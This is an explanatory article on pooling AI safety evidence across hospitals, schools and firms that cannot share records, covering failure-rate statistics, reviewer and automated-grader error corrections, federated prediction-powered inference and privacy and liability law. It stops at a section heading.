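# Pooling safety evidence across institutions that cannot share their deployment data

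## Why one institution's records are too few

AI failures bad enough to worry about, such as a tenfold error in a drug dose, are usually rare, so a single institution sees too few cases to measure how often they happen. Pooled safety evaluation estimates the failure rate across several institutions that use the same AI system but cannot show each other their records. Each institution checks its own cases and sends a small result, often just a count, to a coordinating body, which combines the results and publishes one estimate. Hospitals are the leading example, but schools that use the same tutoring program or firms that use the same customer-service assistant have the same difficulty.

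An institution that contributes results is a participant, and the body that collects them and publishes the joint result is the coordinator. Technical papers often call the participants "clients", "sites" or "silos".

### Failure rates and chance

The failure rate is the number of failures found divided by the number of cases reviewed, under a definition of failure that the participants fix in advance. A hospital that knows of two dangerous errors can't estimate its failure rate unless it also knows whether its staff reviewed 200 cases or 200,000. Cases that nobody reviewed are excluded from the calculation because any of them could contain an undetected failure.

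When failures are rare, the rate a hospital observes can differ greatly from the true rate by chance. Suppose a system's true failure rate is 6 in 10,000 and a hospital reviews 1,500 cases. It would find 0.9 failures on average, but about 41% of the time it would find none, about 37% of the time it would find one, and otherwise it would find two or more. A system that works equally well everywhere could therefore appear to have no failures at one hospital and a failure rate of about 7 or 13 in 10,000 at another.

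A confidence interval measures this luck by giving a range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. Statisticians construct a 95% interval so that, if many people repeated the same review, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance, so if reviewers overlook half the failures, it will be too low, however narrow it is.

### The rule of three

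The commonest result of a small review is zero failures, which is also the easiest to misread. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the probability of finding no failure in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. To get an upper bound, look for the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

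For small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. This is the rule of three, which says that if a review finds no failures in $n$ cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. At any higher true rate, the review would have found at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

The rule gives small institutions only loose bounds. After 1,500 clean cases, the bound is 3/1,500, or 20 failures per 10,000. A hospital that wants to claim fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 needs 30,000 clean cases. If one of those cases is a failure, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the hospital needs about 47,000 cases in total to make the same claim.

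### Six institutions

An invented example shows the benefit of pooling. Six institutions use the same AI system, and each has reviewed some of its own cases for serious failures.

| Institution | Serious failures found | Cases reviewed | Failures per 10,000 | 95% range per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4,000 | 5 | 0.6 to 18 |
| B | 1 | 2,500 | 4 | 0.1 to 22 |
| C | 0 | 1,500 | 0 | below 20 |
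| D | 3 | 6,000 | 5 | 1.0 to 15 |
| E | 6 | 1,000 | 60 | 22 to 130 |
| F | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | below 6 |
| Total | 12 | 20,000 | 6 | 3.1 to 10.5 |

The last column gives the rule-of-three bound for C and F, and exact two-sided (Clopper–Pearson) intervals for the other rows. For the total, the lower end is the rate at which 12 or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 12 or fewer would.

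C can only report "below 20 per 10,000", which is compatible with a system that almost never fails and with one that fails three times as often as the pooled estimate. The ranges for A, B and D each span a factor of ten or more, while the pooled range spans a factor of a little over three. The width of the range depends more on the number of failures than on the number of cases. Relative uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of failures, so 12 failures give a much narrower range than 2.

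The difference matters most when the failure rate rises. Suppose an update doubles the true rate from 6 to 12 per 10,000 cases. C would now expect 1.8 failures in its next 1,500 cases, up from 0.9, and would still have about a one in six chance of seeing none, so it could not tell from its own records that the rate had changed. The six institutions together would expect 24 failures, up from 12, and would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of seeing 12 or fewer.

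If C reviews 1,500 cases a year, it would need more than 13 years to match the pool on its own, and the supplier will have replaced the system long before then. Reviewing faster is expensive because someone has to establish the right answer in every case. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that these answers are often late, costly or unavailable once a clinical model is in use.

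The interval in the bottom row is calculated as if all 20,000 cases had the same failure rate, but institutions' rates may differ by more than chance would explain (heterogeneity).

### Two secrets

In a real project nobody should see this table. Each participant would know its own row, and the coordinator, ideally, only the last one.

Institutions need to protect both people's records, such as a patient's notes or a pupil's conversation with the tutoring program, and their own failure rates. Removing names from the records doesn't protect the failure rate. E's row contains no patient's name, yet a malpractice lawyer or a rival hospital could make good use of "60 per 10,000". Reporting only the combined total of 12 does hide E's count, at least while enough other participants contribute. A bare count can also reveal information about a person. B's single failure concerns one person, and if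 B broke its figures down by ward and month, a colleague might work out who it was.

Institutions keep their records in-house because privacy law and contracts limit what they may share, and because they lose control over who reads a copy once they send it out. Deleting names is weak protection, since other details in a free-text note or chat transcript often identify the person it describes.

### Evaluating together, as opposed to training together

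Federated learning is the better-known version of this arrangement, in which participants build a model together. The coordinator sends out a model, and each participant trains it a little on local data and returns the changed parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The coordinator averages the returned parameters and sends the updated model out again, often for many rounds.

Federated evaluation tests a finished model, which the participants may have bought from a supplier who never shows them the parameters. Each participant tests the model where its own data are stored and sends out only the results. A could send just the numbers 2 and 4,000, so much less can leak than from a training update, which can contain millions of numbers.

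Mistakes are harder to catch in an evaluation than in training. Damage from a bad training round tends to show up when someone later tests the model, but no later test checks the evaluation. The estimate is also based on only 12 failures, so if a participant forgets or invents one, the joint rate shifts by 8%.

### Who is asking for this evidence

On 30 September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices, asked for evidence on how AI devices perform in clinical use (Newberger, *Request for Comments*, 2025). The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that developers test many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that such tests are not designed to predict behavior in a changing clinic. A device's performance can decline as patients, equipment and guidelines change, which is usually called drift. The request has six groups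 of questions, on metrics, monitoring methods, data sources, what should trigger a closer look, how staff use the devices, and practical barriers, including how to protect patient privacy. It proposes no policy. Nearly every question concerns what a respondent does with its own devices, and none covers how hospitals could combine their results.

The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), written on behalf of nearly 5,000 member organizations, argues that suppliers should be responsible for making sure their products keep working properly. It warns that rural and other poorly funded hospitals may lack the staff to keep measuring performance. It also criticizes the FDA's existing tool for reporting device problems, which has categories for malfunction, injury and death but no field for problems such as a mismatch between the training data and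 a hospital's patients.

The association's first demand has a limit, because a supplier can see what its system produced, but whether that output was wrong or hurt anyone is usually in the hospital's records. Hospital staff therefore have to do at least part of the counting. The staffing problem is more serious for pooling, because the hospitals with the fewest cases would gain most from a joint estimate but are least able to contribute to it.

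The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2025) supports sharing data across institutions and reporting performance in aggregate. It also asks for common data standards and clear definitions so that assessments at different sites are comparable.

The existing evidence is thin. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment, and they describe existing monitoring as manual and sporadic. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on all 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Of these, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 3 had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

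Since the request, the FDA has taken several steps, none yet binding. On 18 August 2026 it issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes monitoring after release among its topics (FDA, 2026). The paper has drawn more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life has been in draft since January 2025, and finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

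The most concrete step is a contract with ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates patient safety, which ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December. Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that a group of hospitals will contribute to an analysis of 12 months of data from devices in use, with the findings shown on public dashboards. Recruitment runs until March 2027, so any findings are some way off. Yesil does not specify whether the hospitals will share case records or only results, a choice that largely determines whether the two secrets are protected.

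ECRI also runs a network to which clinicians can report problems, and in 2026 it extended the network to AI errors. These reports help show what kinds of failure occur, but they cannot give a failure rate, because nobody reports the cases a system gets right and the total number of cases is therefore unknown. A survey does not give a rate either. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* describes an ECRI survey of 124 leaders in quality, safety and compliance. Nearly a third had met an AI output they thought wrong or misleading in the past year, and 9% reported an error that had reached a patient or affected care. That 9% is about eleven respondents, and the number of cases they were reporting is unknown.

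### Two rows that stand out

Even if every participant reported a proper numerator and denominator, a problem would remain, and it appears in two rows of the example. E's rate is ten times the pooled rate, and F has found nothing in 5,000 cases.

Chance is unlikely to explain E's result. If the failure rate were 6 per 10,000, a review of 1,000 cases would find six or more failures about 4 times in 100,000. F's result is less unusual than it looks. A, B, C and D together found 6 failures in 14,000 cases, and at that rate a participant with 5,000 cases would find none about 12% of the time.

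The system may really do worse at E, perhaps because E's cases are harder, or E's reviewers may look more carefully than the others. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Schabacker's example of a weak check is a clinician glancing at an X-ray that an AI system has already interpreted. The hospital can record that a human looked without knowing how often such looks catch a serious error. If F's reviewers work like that and catch one failure in four, F's clean record supports a bound of 24 per 10,000, not the 6 in the table. F may also have found failures and left them out, or E's figures may be false.

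The counts are consistent with all of these explanations, and the pooled rate depends on which one is true. The rate is 6 per 10,000 if E is included and 3.2 per 10,000 if it is not.

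## Defining a failure and counting it the same way everywhere

Adding up the six institutions' counts makes sense only if all six counted the same thing. If A counts every tenfold dosing error that the AI system drafts and B counts only those that reach a patient, their rates will differ even if the system behaves identically in both places. Participants therefore need a written protocol. They need to agree on it before anyone opens a record, because a hospital that has already seen its failures can usually find a reason to exclude the embarrassing ones, perhaps without noticing.

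The table lists the main choices, with invented wording for an AI system that drafts drug orders.

| Choice | Possible wording | How participants can diverge |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The drafted dose is at least ten times the correct dose | One hospital counts every dose that a pharmacist changed |
| Severity | The dose could cause lasting harm if a nurse gave it | One hospital counts only doses that did cause harm |
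| Unit | One drafted order | One hospital counts patients |
| Time window | Errors that staff discover within 30 days | One hospital follows up for a year and finds more |
| Exclusions | Orders for experimental drugs | One hospital also leaves out its emergency department |
| Version | The supplier's version number and the local settings | Half of one hospital's cases predate an update |
| Selection | A random sample of all orders | One hospital reviews only complaints |

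Severity is probably the hardest of these to settle. If only harmful errors count, a hospital whose pharmacists catch more errors will report a lower rate, so the joint rate will measure the pharmacists as well as the software. Counting every dangerous draft measures the software alone, and the larger number of failures makes the estimate more precise. Participants can record both figures, but they can't add one hospital's count of harmful errors to another's count of dangerous drafts.

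The version matters because hospitals with the same product often run it differently. For example, Epic's sepsis model warns staff about patients at risk of a life-threatening reaction to infection, and each health system chooses the score that triggers an alert and can have the model reweighted to fit its own patients. Participants who want separate figures for particular groups of patients should also name those groups in advance, since an average can hide a decline in one of them, as Dolin and colleagues point out.

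### The unit of analysis

Institution A found 2 failures in 4,000 cases, or 5 per 10,000. Suppose each case is one output and the average hospital visit produces five outputs. The 4,000 cases then come from 800 visits, and if the two failures occurred in different visits, the rate is 25 per 10,000 visits. Both rates are correct, but a coordinator can't meaningfully add A's count of outputs to B's count of visits.

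Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that a model can look excellent or poor depending on the unit of analysis. They studied version 2 of Epic's sepsis model in 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals, of which 1,049 (3.3%) involved sepsis. The model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Staff did not see the scores during the study, so they could not act on them.

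Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen case with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that scores every case with sepsis above every case without it has an AUC of 1.

Tuttle and colleagues first counted by hospitalization, keeping one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86. They then counted by individual prediction. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, they took the patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. The average AUC was 0.62.

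Both analyses used the same model and the same patients. One of several causes of the drop is that the first method uses scores from the eight hours before sepsis, which nobody at the bedside could identify at the time. The method also ignores false alarms that a patient with sepsis set off earlier in the stay. The size of the drop also depends on the other choices, and an earlier study in four health systems, which used a 12-hour window, found a smaller drop.

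Even a model with the better AUC can raise many false alarms, because AUC measures only how well the model ranks cases. With an alert threshold of 25, the model flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis and 12.4% of the others. In 10,000 stays, that is about 204 correct alerts and 1,199 false ones, so only 14.5% of alerts were right. Counted by prediction rather than by stay, only 4% were right, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals often mute alerts for a while after one fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts for patients who went on to develop sepsis. A protocol for a system like this has to state both the muting rule and the unit of counting.

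In schools, the same problem can look small or large depending on whether errors are counted per piece of feedback or per student. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined feedback that GPT-4 wrote for 70 students on a mock statistics exam in Munich. About 7% of the 2,389 pieces of feedback contained an error, although the model had been given the correct answers. Each student received about 34 pieces, so if the errors were spread at random, about 92% of the students received at least one faulty explanation.

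### Choosing which cases to review

Herklotz and colleagues used a deliberately broad definition of error, which included anything that might mislead or confuse a first-semester student. One of them read all 2,389 pieces of feedback, and a second checked the ones the first had flagged. They disagreed on eight and changed five. This second check could remove false alarms but was much less likely to find errors the first reader had missed.

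*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a far lower rate from a trial in five British secondary schools. Human tutors approved or edited every message that an AI mathematics tutor drafted before a student saw it. The tutors later reviewed the edits and found five factual errors, or 0.14% of the 3,617 drafts. The rate in Munich was fifty times higher. Some of the gap must come from the AI systems, since the Munich exam used a 2023 version of GPT-4, but the definitions and the reviews also differed, and we can't tell from the two percentages how much each contributed.

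The British figure may be too low because the later review covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten. The denominator also included 2,691 drafts that tutors had sent unchanged after reading them once, in the middle of a live session. If 1% of those contained an error that the tutor overlooked, the total would be about 32 errors instead of 5, and the rate would be about 0.9%.

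A random sample avoids this problem, but it is inefficient when failures are rare. Reviewers can instead review a larger share of the cases where they expect failures, provided they know each case's chance of selection. Suppose a firm's AI customer-service agent, which can issue refunds and cancel orders, handles 10,000 conversations, and customers complain about 500 of them. The firm reviews all 500 and finds five wrong actions, then reviews a random tenth of the other 9,500 and finds one. That one represents about ten, so the estimate is 15 wrong actions per 10,000 conversations. Dividing the six wrong actions found by the 1,450 conversations reviewed would give 41 per 10,000, almost three times the estimate.

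### Correcting for imperfect reviewers

Even with the same definition and a random sample, some reviewers notice more than others. Let $p$ be the true failure rate, $s$ the share of true failures that reviewers recognize (their sensitivity) and $f$ the share of correct outputs that they wrongly mark as failures. The rate they observe, $q$, is then

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

The first term counts the real failures that they catch and the second their false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

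$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose two firms use the same customer-service agent, and at both it takes a wrong action in 1% of conversations. Reviewers at the first firm can see the order history. They catch 90% of the wrong actions but also flag 0.6% of the correct ones, so the firm reports 0.90% + 0.59% = 1.49%. Reviewers at the second firm see only the transcript. They catch half of the wrong actions and flag no correct ones, so the firm reports 0.50%. The reported rates differ threefold only because the reviewing differs. Applying the formula gives (1.49 − 0.6)/(90 − 0.6), or about 1%, for the first firm and 0.50/50, or 1%, for the second.

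Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated graders (AI models that judge another system's outputs) and estimates $s$ and $f$ from a calibration set of cases with known answers.

The correction is less reliable when failures are rare, because false alarms can far outnumber real failures. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of peer review, used the correction on a grader that judged whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the grader recognized 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of the 94 others, so $s$ was 87% and $f$ was 3.2%. Even a grader this accurate would flag about 324 outputs if it checked 10,000 containing 6 real failures, and only 5 of those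 flagged would be real failures. Recovering the true count of 6 would require knowing $f$ very precisely, but 3 mistakes in 94 are consistent with any $f$ from about 0.7% to 9%.

The same arithmetic applies to E, which reported 60 failures per 10,000 when the joint rate was 6. A modest false-alarm rate could explain the difference. If E's reviewers wrongly marked one correct output in 185 as a failure, they would report about 60 per 10,000 from a system whose true rate was 6. Better detection can't explain it, because reviewers who caught every real failure would still find only 6.

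Participants can measure $s$ and $f$ by giving all their reviewers the same test cases, or by having experts re-review a random sample, which also serves as an audit. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires real failures. If 6 in 10,000 cases are failures, a random sample would need about 117,000 cases to contain 70 of them. Planting known errors among the test cases takes less work, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

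### Incident reports have no denominator

Voluntary reports, such as those in ECRI's network, lack a count of all cases, and clinicians don't report every failure either. The number of reports is roughly

$$\text{reports} = \text{uses} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{share of failures that someone notices and reports}$$

Thirty reports could come from 100,000 uses with one in ten failures reported, which is a rate of 30 failures per 10,000 uses. They could also come from a million uses with half the failures reported, which is a rate of 0.6 per 10,000.

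Usage logs would show how much the system is used, but the share of failures that staff report would still be unknown, and it changes over time. News coverage of one accident can double a month's reports even when the system's behavior has not changed. A falling count may only mean that staff have stopped reporting failures. Reports can still help with writing the protocol and provide real failures for the test cases.

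### Combining an automated grader with human labels

Reviewing enough cases by hand is expensive, so it is tempting to let an automated grader check everything. The grader's raw failure rate will usually be biased, for the reasons above. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small human-labeled sample to remove the bias. The grader marks $N$ cases, with $g_i = 1$ if it sees a failure and 0 if not. People then label a separate random sample of $n$ cases, $h_j$, which the grader marks as well. The estimate is

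$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (g_j - h_j)$$

The first term is the failure rate according to the grader, and the second is the grader's average error, measured on cases where people know the answer. The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the grader is, and it doesn't require working out $s$ or $f$.

In the customer-service example, the grader checks 100,000 conversations and flags 2,300, or 2.3%. People label another 2,000 conversations and find 40 wrong actions. The grader flags 44 of those 2,000, 36 correctly and 8 wrongly, and misses 4 wrong actions. It therefore overestimates the failure rate in this sample by (44 − 40)/2,000, or 0.2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the agent is 2.3% − 0.2% = 2.1%.

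Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the estimate. Write $q$ for the share of cases that the grader flags, $d$ for the share on which the grader and the human disagree, and $b$ for the average error. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N} + \frac{d - b^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.023 \times 0.977}{100{,}000} + \frac{0.006 - 0.002^2}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.0018$$

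That gives a 95% interval of about 1.75% to 2.45%. The 2,000 human labels alone would give an estimate of 2.0%, with an interval of 1.4% to 2.6%. Without the grader, the firm would need about 6,000 human labels to get an equally narrow interval.

The second term under the root also shows when the method stops helping. Without a grader, the corresponding term is $p(1-p)/n$, which is close to $p/n$ when failures are rare. So when the grader has checked a very large number of cases, it improves the estimate only if it disagrees with people less often than failures occur. In the example, there were 40 failures and the grader disagreed with people 12 times. With 32 false alarms and 8 misses, it would have disagreed 40 times and would not have improved the estimate.

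A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the grader's contribution by a weight, usually between 0 and 1, and lowers the weight when the grader is poor. With enough labels, it does no worse than using the human labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a grader that explains half the variation in the human labels roughly halves the number of labels needed. The customer-service grader explains about 73%. The peer-review grader, applied to failures at 6 per 10,000, would explain a little over 1% and save almost no labels. For serious failures as rare as those in the six-institution example, a grader is useful mainly if it almost never raises a false alarm.

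The rule of thumb also becomes unreliable below about 20 labeled cases. When failures are rare, even thousands of labels can be too few. If 6 in 10,000 cases are failures, a random sample of 2,000 contains about one. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which develops a method for choosing which cases people should label, reports severe undercoverage on one dataset of rare events, meaning that the method's intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have.

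*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions under which the method's guarantees hold. The labeled cases must be a random sample of the same population, because the grader's errors on unusual cases don't reveal its errors on ordinary ones. The grader must not have been trained on the labeled cases, or it will look more accurate than it is. It also needs complete inputs for every case. On housing data, using the same records for training and correction made the intervals too narrow. When a case's chance of being labeled depended on its unknown answer, every method gave biased results, including the one that used only human labels.

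### The federated version

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Prediction-Powered Inference from Decentralized Data*, extended the method to participants that can't share records. In their version, called Fed-PPI, each participant $k$ computes its own corrected estimate $\hat p_k$ from its $N_k$ unlabeled and $n_k$ labeled cases. The joint estimate weights each participant by its share of all cases:

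$$\hat p = \sum_k w_k\,\hat p_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{N_k + n_k}{\sum_j (N_j + n_j)}$$

To compute this and a confidence interval, the coordinator needs six numbers from each participant: the two case counts, the average and variance of the grades, and the average and variance of the errors.

Luo and colleagues tested Fed-PPI on six scientific problems, including estimating the share of galaxies with spiral arms, the share of Amazon rainforest lost between 2000 and 2015, and the link between income and private health insurance. They divided each dataset among five simulated participants, with 10% of the cases labeled. They assigned the cases either at random or after sorting them by predicted value, so that one participant held mostly low values and another mostly high ones. After sorting, some participants' own intervals missed the overall true value, but the joint interval still contained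 it and was usually close to the interval computed from pooled records.

The number of labels mattered more than the split. With 1% of cases labeled, the joint interval for deforestation ran from 7.8% to 47.5%, around a true value of 15.2%. With 30% labeled, it ran from 14.5% to 20.7%, almost the same as with pooled records (14.2% to 20.5%).

The most relevant result for rare failures came when Luo and colleagues divided the data among 20 participants. Some of the individual intervals ran from 0 to 0 because those participants had no positive cases among their few labels, so the formula gave an estimate and a variance of zero. C's record of no failures would produce the same false certainty, although the rule of three puts its upper bound at 20 per 10,000. The joint interval did not shrink to zero, but its estimated shares, 26% for galaxies and 15% for forests, were hundreds of times higher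 than the failure rate in the six-institution example.

Two details of Fed-PPI need attention before anyone uses it for safety evidence. As Luo and colleagues describe the procedure, participants train the predictive model together on their local data and then measure its errors on labeled cases from the same data. Song and colleagues warn about this double use, which a ready-made grader avoids. The interval formula also divides by the total number of labels, as if participants had labeled in proportion to their caseloads. They did in the experiments, but real hospitals may not. Suppose two hospitals have equal caseloads and equally accurate graders, but one labels 100 cases and the other 1,900. The correct interval is about 2.3 times as wide as the formula gives, because the hospital with 100 labels still counts for half of the estimate.

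### When the grader errs differently at each site

A grader that works well at one hospital may misread the abbreviations at another. Suppose it catches 90% of failures at the first site and 45% at the second, with no false alarms, and the true failure rate is 2% at both. At the second site it flags 0.9% of cases. If the second site corrects for missed failures by dividing by the first site's 0.90, it reports a rate of 1%, half the true rate, and cannot detect the error from its own figures.

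*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a borrowed calibration can distort a comparison. The study compared AI models, not sites, but the arithmetic is the same. On biology questions from a standard benchmark, the model Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Two automated graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and their raw grades put Gemma about 12 points behind. A correction calibrated on one model and applied to both put Gemma 33 points behind with one grader and 22 with the other. The confidence intervals excluded zero, so the wrong result appeared certain. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at 13 to 15 points.

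The shared correction did so much damage because the formula divides by $s - f$, and a small divisor magnifies any error in the numerator. For one grader, $s - f$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting $s - f$ separately for each model, with a confidence interval, and making a weaker claim when the values are low or far apart. Hospitals could do the same for each site.

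Fed-PPI can handle a grader whose errors differ from site to site, because each participant corrects the grader with its own labels. This correction is hardest for small participants. C would expect about one failure among its 1,500 cases, so even if its staff labeled every case, they could measure how often the grader raises false alarms but could hardly measure how often it misses failures.

Later methods are meant to borrow only some information from other sites. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) uses one predictor for many parallel estimates and shares information among them, which adds a little bias but reduces noise. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a language model's failure rate together with the grader's $s$ and $f$, using human labels to keep $s$ and $f$ within a plausible range. One version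 groups cases by the grader's confidence and lets the grader's error rates differ between groups. Its mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than the best rival method's, with the largest gains where labels were few. A coordinator could treat each hospital as a group, though Shen and colleagues did not test that.

All of these methods assume that the human labels are correct. If F's staff recognize only one failure in four, a grader that F corrects with their labels will also miss the other three, and the interval around the result will be narrower than before.

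## Choosing where the evaluation runs and what may leave

Once participants agree on what qualifies as a failure, they have to decide where to count failures and what each of them will send out. Privacy law restricts what they may send about patients and students, and competition law restricts what rival firms may tell each other, but both leave a good deal of room for sharing counts.

### Legal limits by sector

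The main regulation for US hospitals is the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which covers health information that could identify a patient and stops applying once the hospital has de-identified it. A hospital can de-identify information by having an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small, or by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates and most places smaller than a state. The second method fails if the hospital actually knows that the remaining details could identify someone. HIPAA also allows a contractor to combine identifiable records from several hospitals to analyze the quality of their care. Each hospital must first sign a business associate agreement, which binds the contractor to protect the records.

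The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, with stricter rules for health data, and exempts anonymous information. National authorities have disagreed about when data count as anonymous. *Revolutionizing Medical Data Sharing Using Advanced Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (Scheibner, Raisaro and colleagues, 2020) reports that France treated data as personal if there was even a theoretical chance of identifying someone, while Ireland and Germany asked whether identification was reasonably likely. The EU's Court of Justice moved toward the second reading in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), holding that coded data are not automatically personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to link the codes to people.

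A US rule in force since 2025 also limits cross-border projects by restricting transfers of bulk sensitive data to "countries of concern", which include China. *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (2026) warns academic hospitals that the rule can also cover transfers to individuals who live in such a country or work for an organization there. The rule applies even if the data is de-identified or encrypted, and the threshold for health data is 10,000 people. A registry with the six institutions' 20,000 cases could exceed that threshold, but a list of six counts almost certainly would not.

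Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), US schools that receive federal money generally need consent to disclose identifiable information from a student's record, though there are exceptions, including one for studies to improve instruction. Information counts as identifiable if a reasonable person in the school community, with no personal knowledge of the circumstances, could work out with reasonable certainty who the student is. Even a few details can meet this standard, because school communities are small and their members share what they know about each other.

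Firms worry more about each other. US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a firm should have a confidentiality agreement with the coordinator before sending its failure rate. Competition law (section 1 of the Sherman Act in the US and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty) prohibits agreements that restrain competition. Rivals can break it by exchanging information, and the exchange can also serve as evidence of a cartel. Failure counts are less sensitive than prices, but firms that use them to agree on which supplier to drop take a serious risk.

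US authorities used to offer a safe harbor for healthcare providers that pooled price and cost data. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five providers had to contribute to each figure, with none supplying more than 25% of it. The authorities withdrew the safe harbor in 2023, but it is still a useful rough standard. The six institutions would not meet it, because D supplies 30% of the cases and E supplies half of the failures.

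### When a count is still personal data

Statistics about very small groups can identify people, as Scheibner and colleagues point out, and neither HIPAA nor the GDPR sets a minimum group size. Agencies have set their own minimums. The US agency that runs Medicare, for example, bars users of its data from publishing any count from 1 to 10. Under that rule, A, B, D and E would have to withhold their failure counts, but the coordinator could publish the total of 12, which is just above the limit. If five of the institutions published their counts anyway, anyone could subtract them from the total to find the sixth.

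Splitting the total by age group or month makes the groups even smaller, so the protocol should list the breakdowns that participants may send. Participants can also hide small counts with secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum across participants, or add random noise to published figures.

### Whether a court can obtain the findings

E's lawyers may worry more about a malpractice suit than about privacy law. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, US healthcare providers can send safety analyses to a patient safety organization, a body the government lists for this purpose. Material that a provider prepares for and reports to such an organization is privileged, so with narrow exceptions a plaintiff can't obtain it or use it in court. If the coordinator were a patient safety organization, E could report its 6 failures in 1,000 cases with much less fear that a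 plaintiff would use them against it.

The privilege doesn't cover the patient's chart or other original records, so an injured patient can still prove what happened. It also doesn't cover records that a hospital keeps for another purpose, such as a report that state law requires. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court ordered a hospital to hand over such incident reports even though the hospital had placed them in its patient safety system. If the FDA or a state requires hospitals to count AI failures, they probably won't be able to keep those counts out of court. The coordinator can publish the joint rate once nobody can identify a patient or provider from it, but the published figure loses its protection, so a plaintiff could cite it against the supplier.

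Schools and customer-service firms have no equivalent statute. They can sign confidentiality agreements, but a court can order disclosure despite such an agreement.

In aviation, by contrast, US pilots and air traffic controllers have been able since 1976 to report safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration may not use these reports to penalize anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. This ban does not apply to the courts. Airlines' own voluntary reporting programs have weaker protection, and in 2008 a federal court in Kentucky refused to treat one airline's reports as privileged in lawsuits over a fatal crash.

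### Four arrangements

Within these limits, participants can organize the work in four main ways.

| Arrangement | What leaves the site | Whom participants must trust | Main cost | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every site runs the same script | Counts | The coordinator, who sees each site's counts | Staff time at every site | The script misreads local records |
| The model travels to the data | Performance scores | The sites, which hold a copy of the model | Computers and weeks of setup | Software failures and wrong labels |
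| Records go to a registry | Records without direct identifiers | The registry | Fees and de-identification | Leftover identifiers and wrong labels |
| Model and data meet in a secure enclave | Encrypted records | The chip maker and cloud operator | Legal agreements and code review | A flaw in the program or hardware |

### Running the same script at every site

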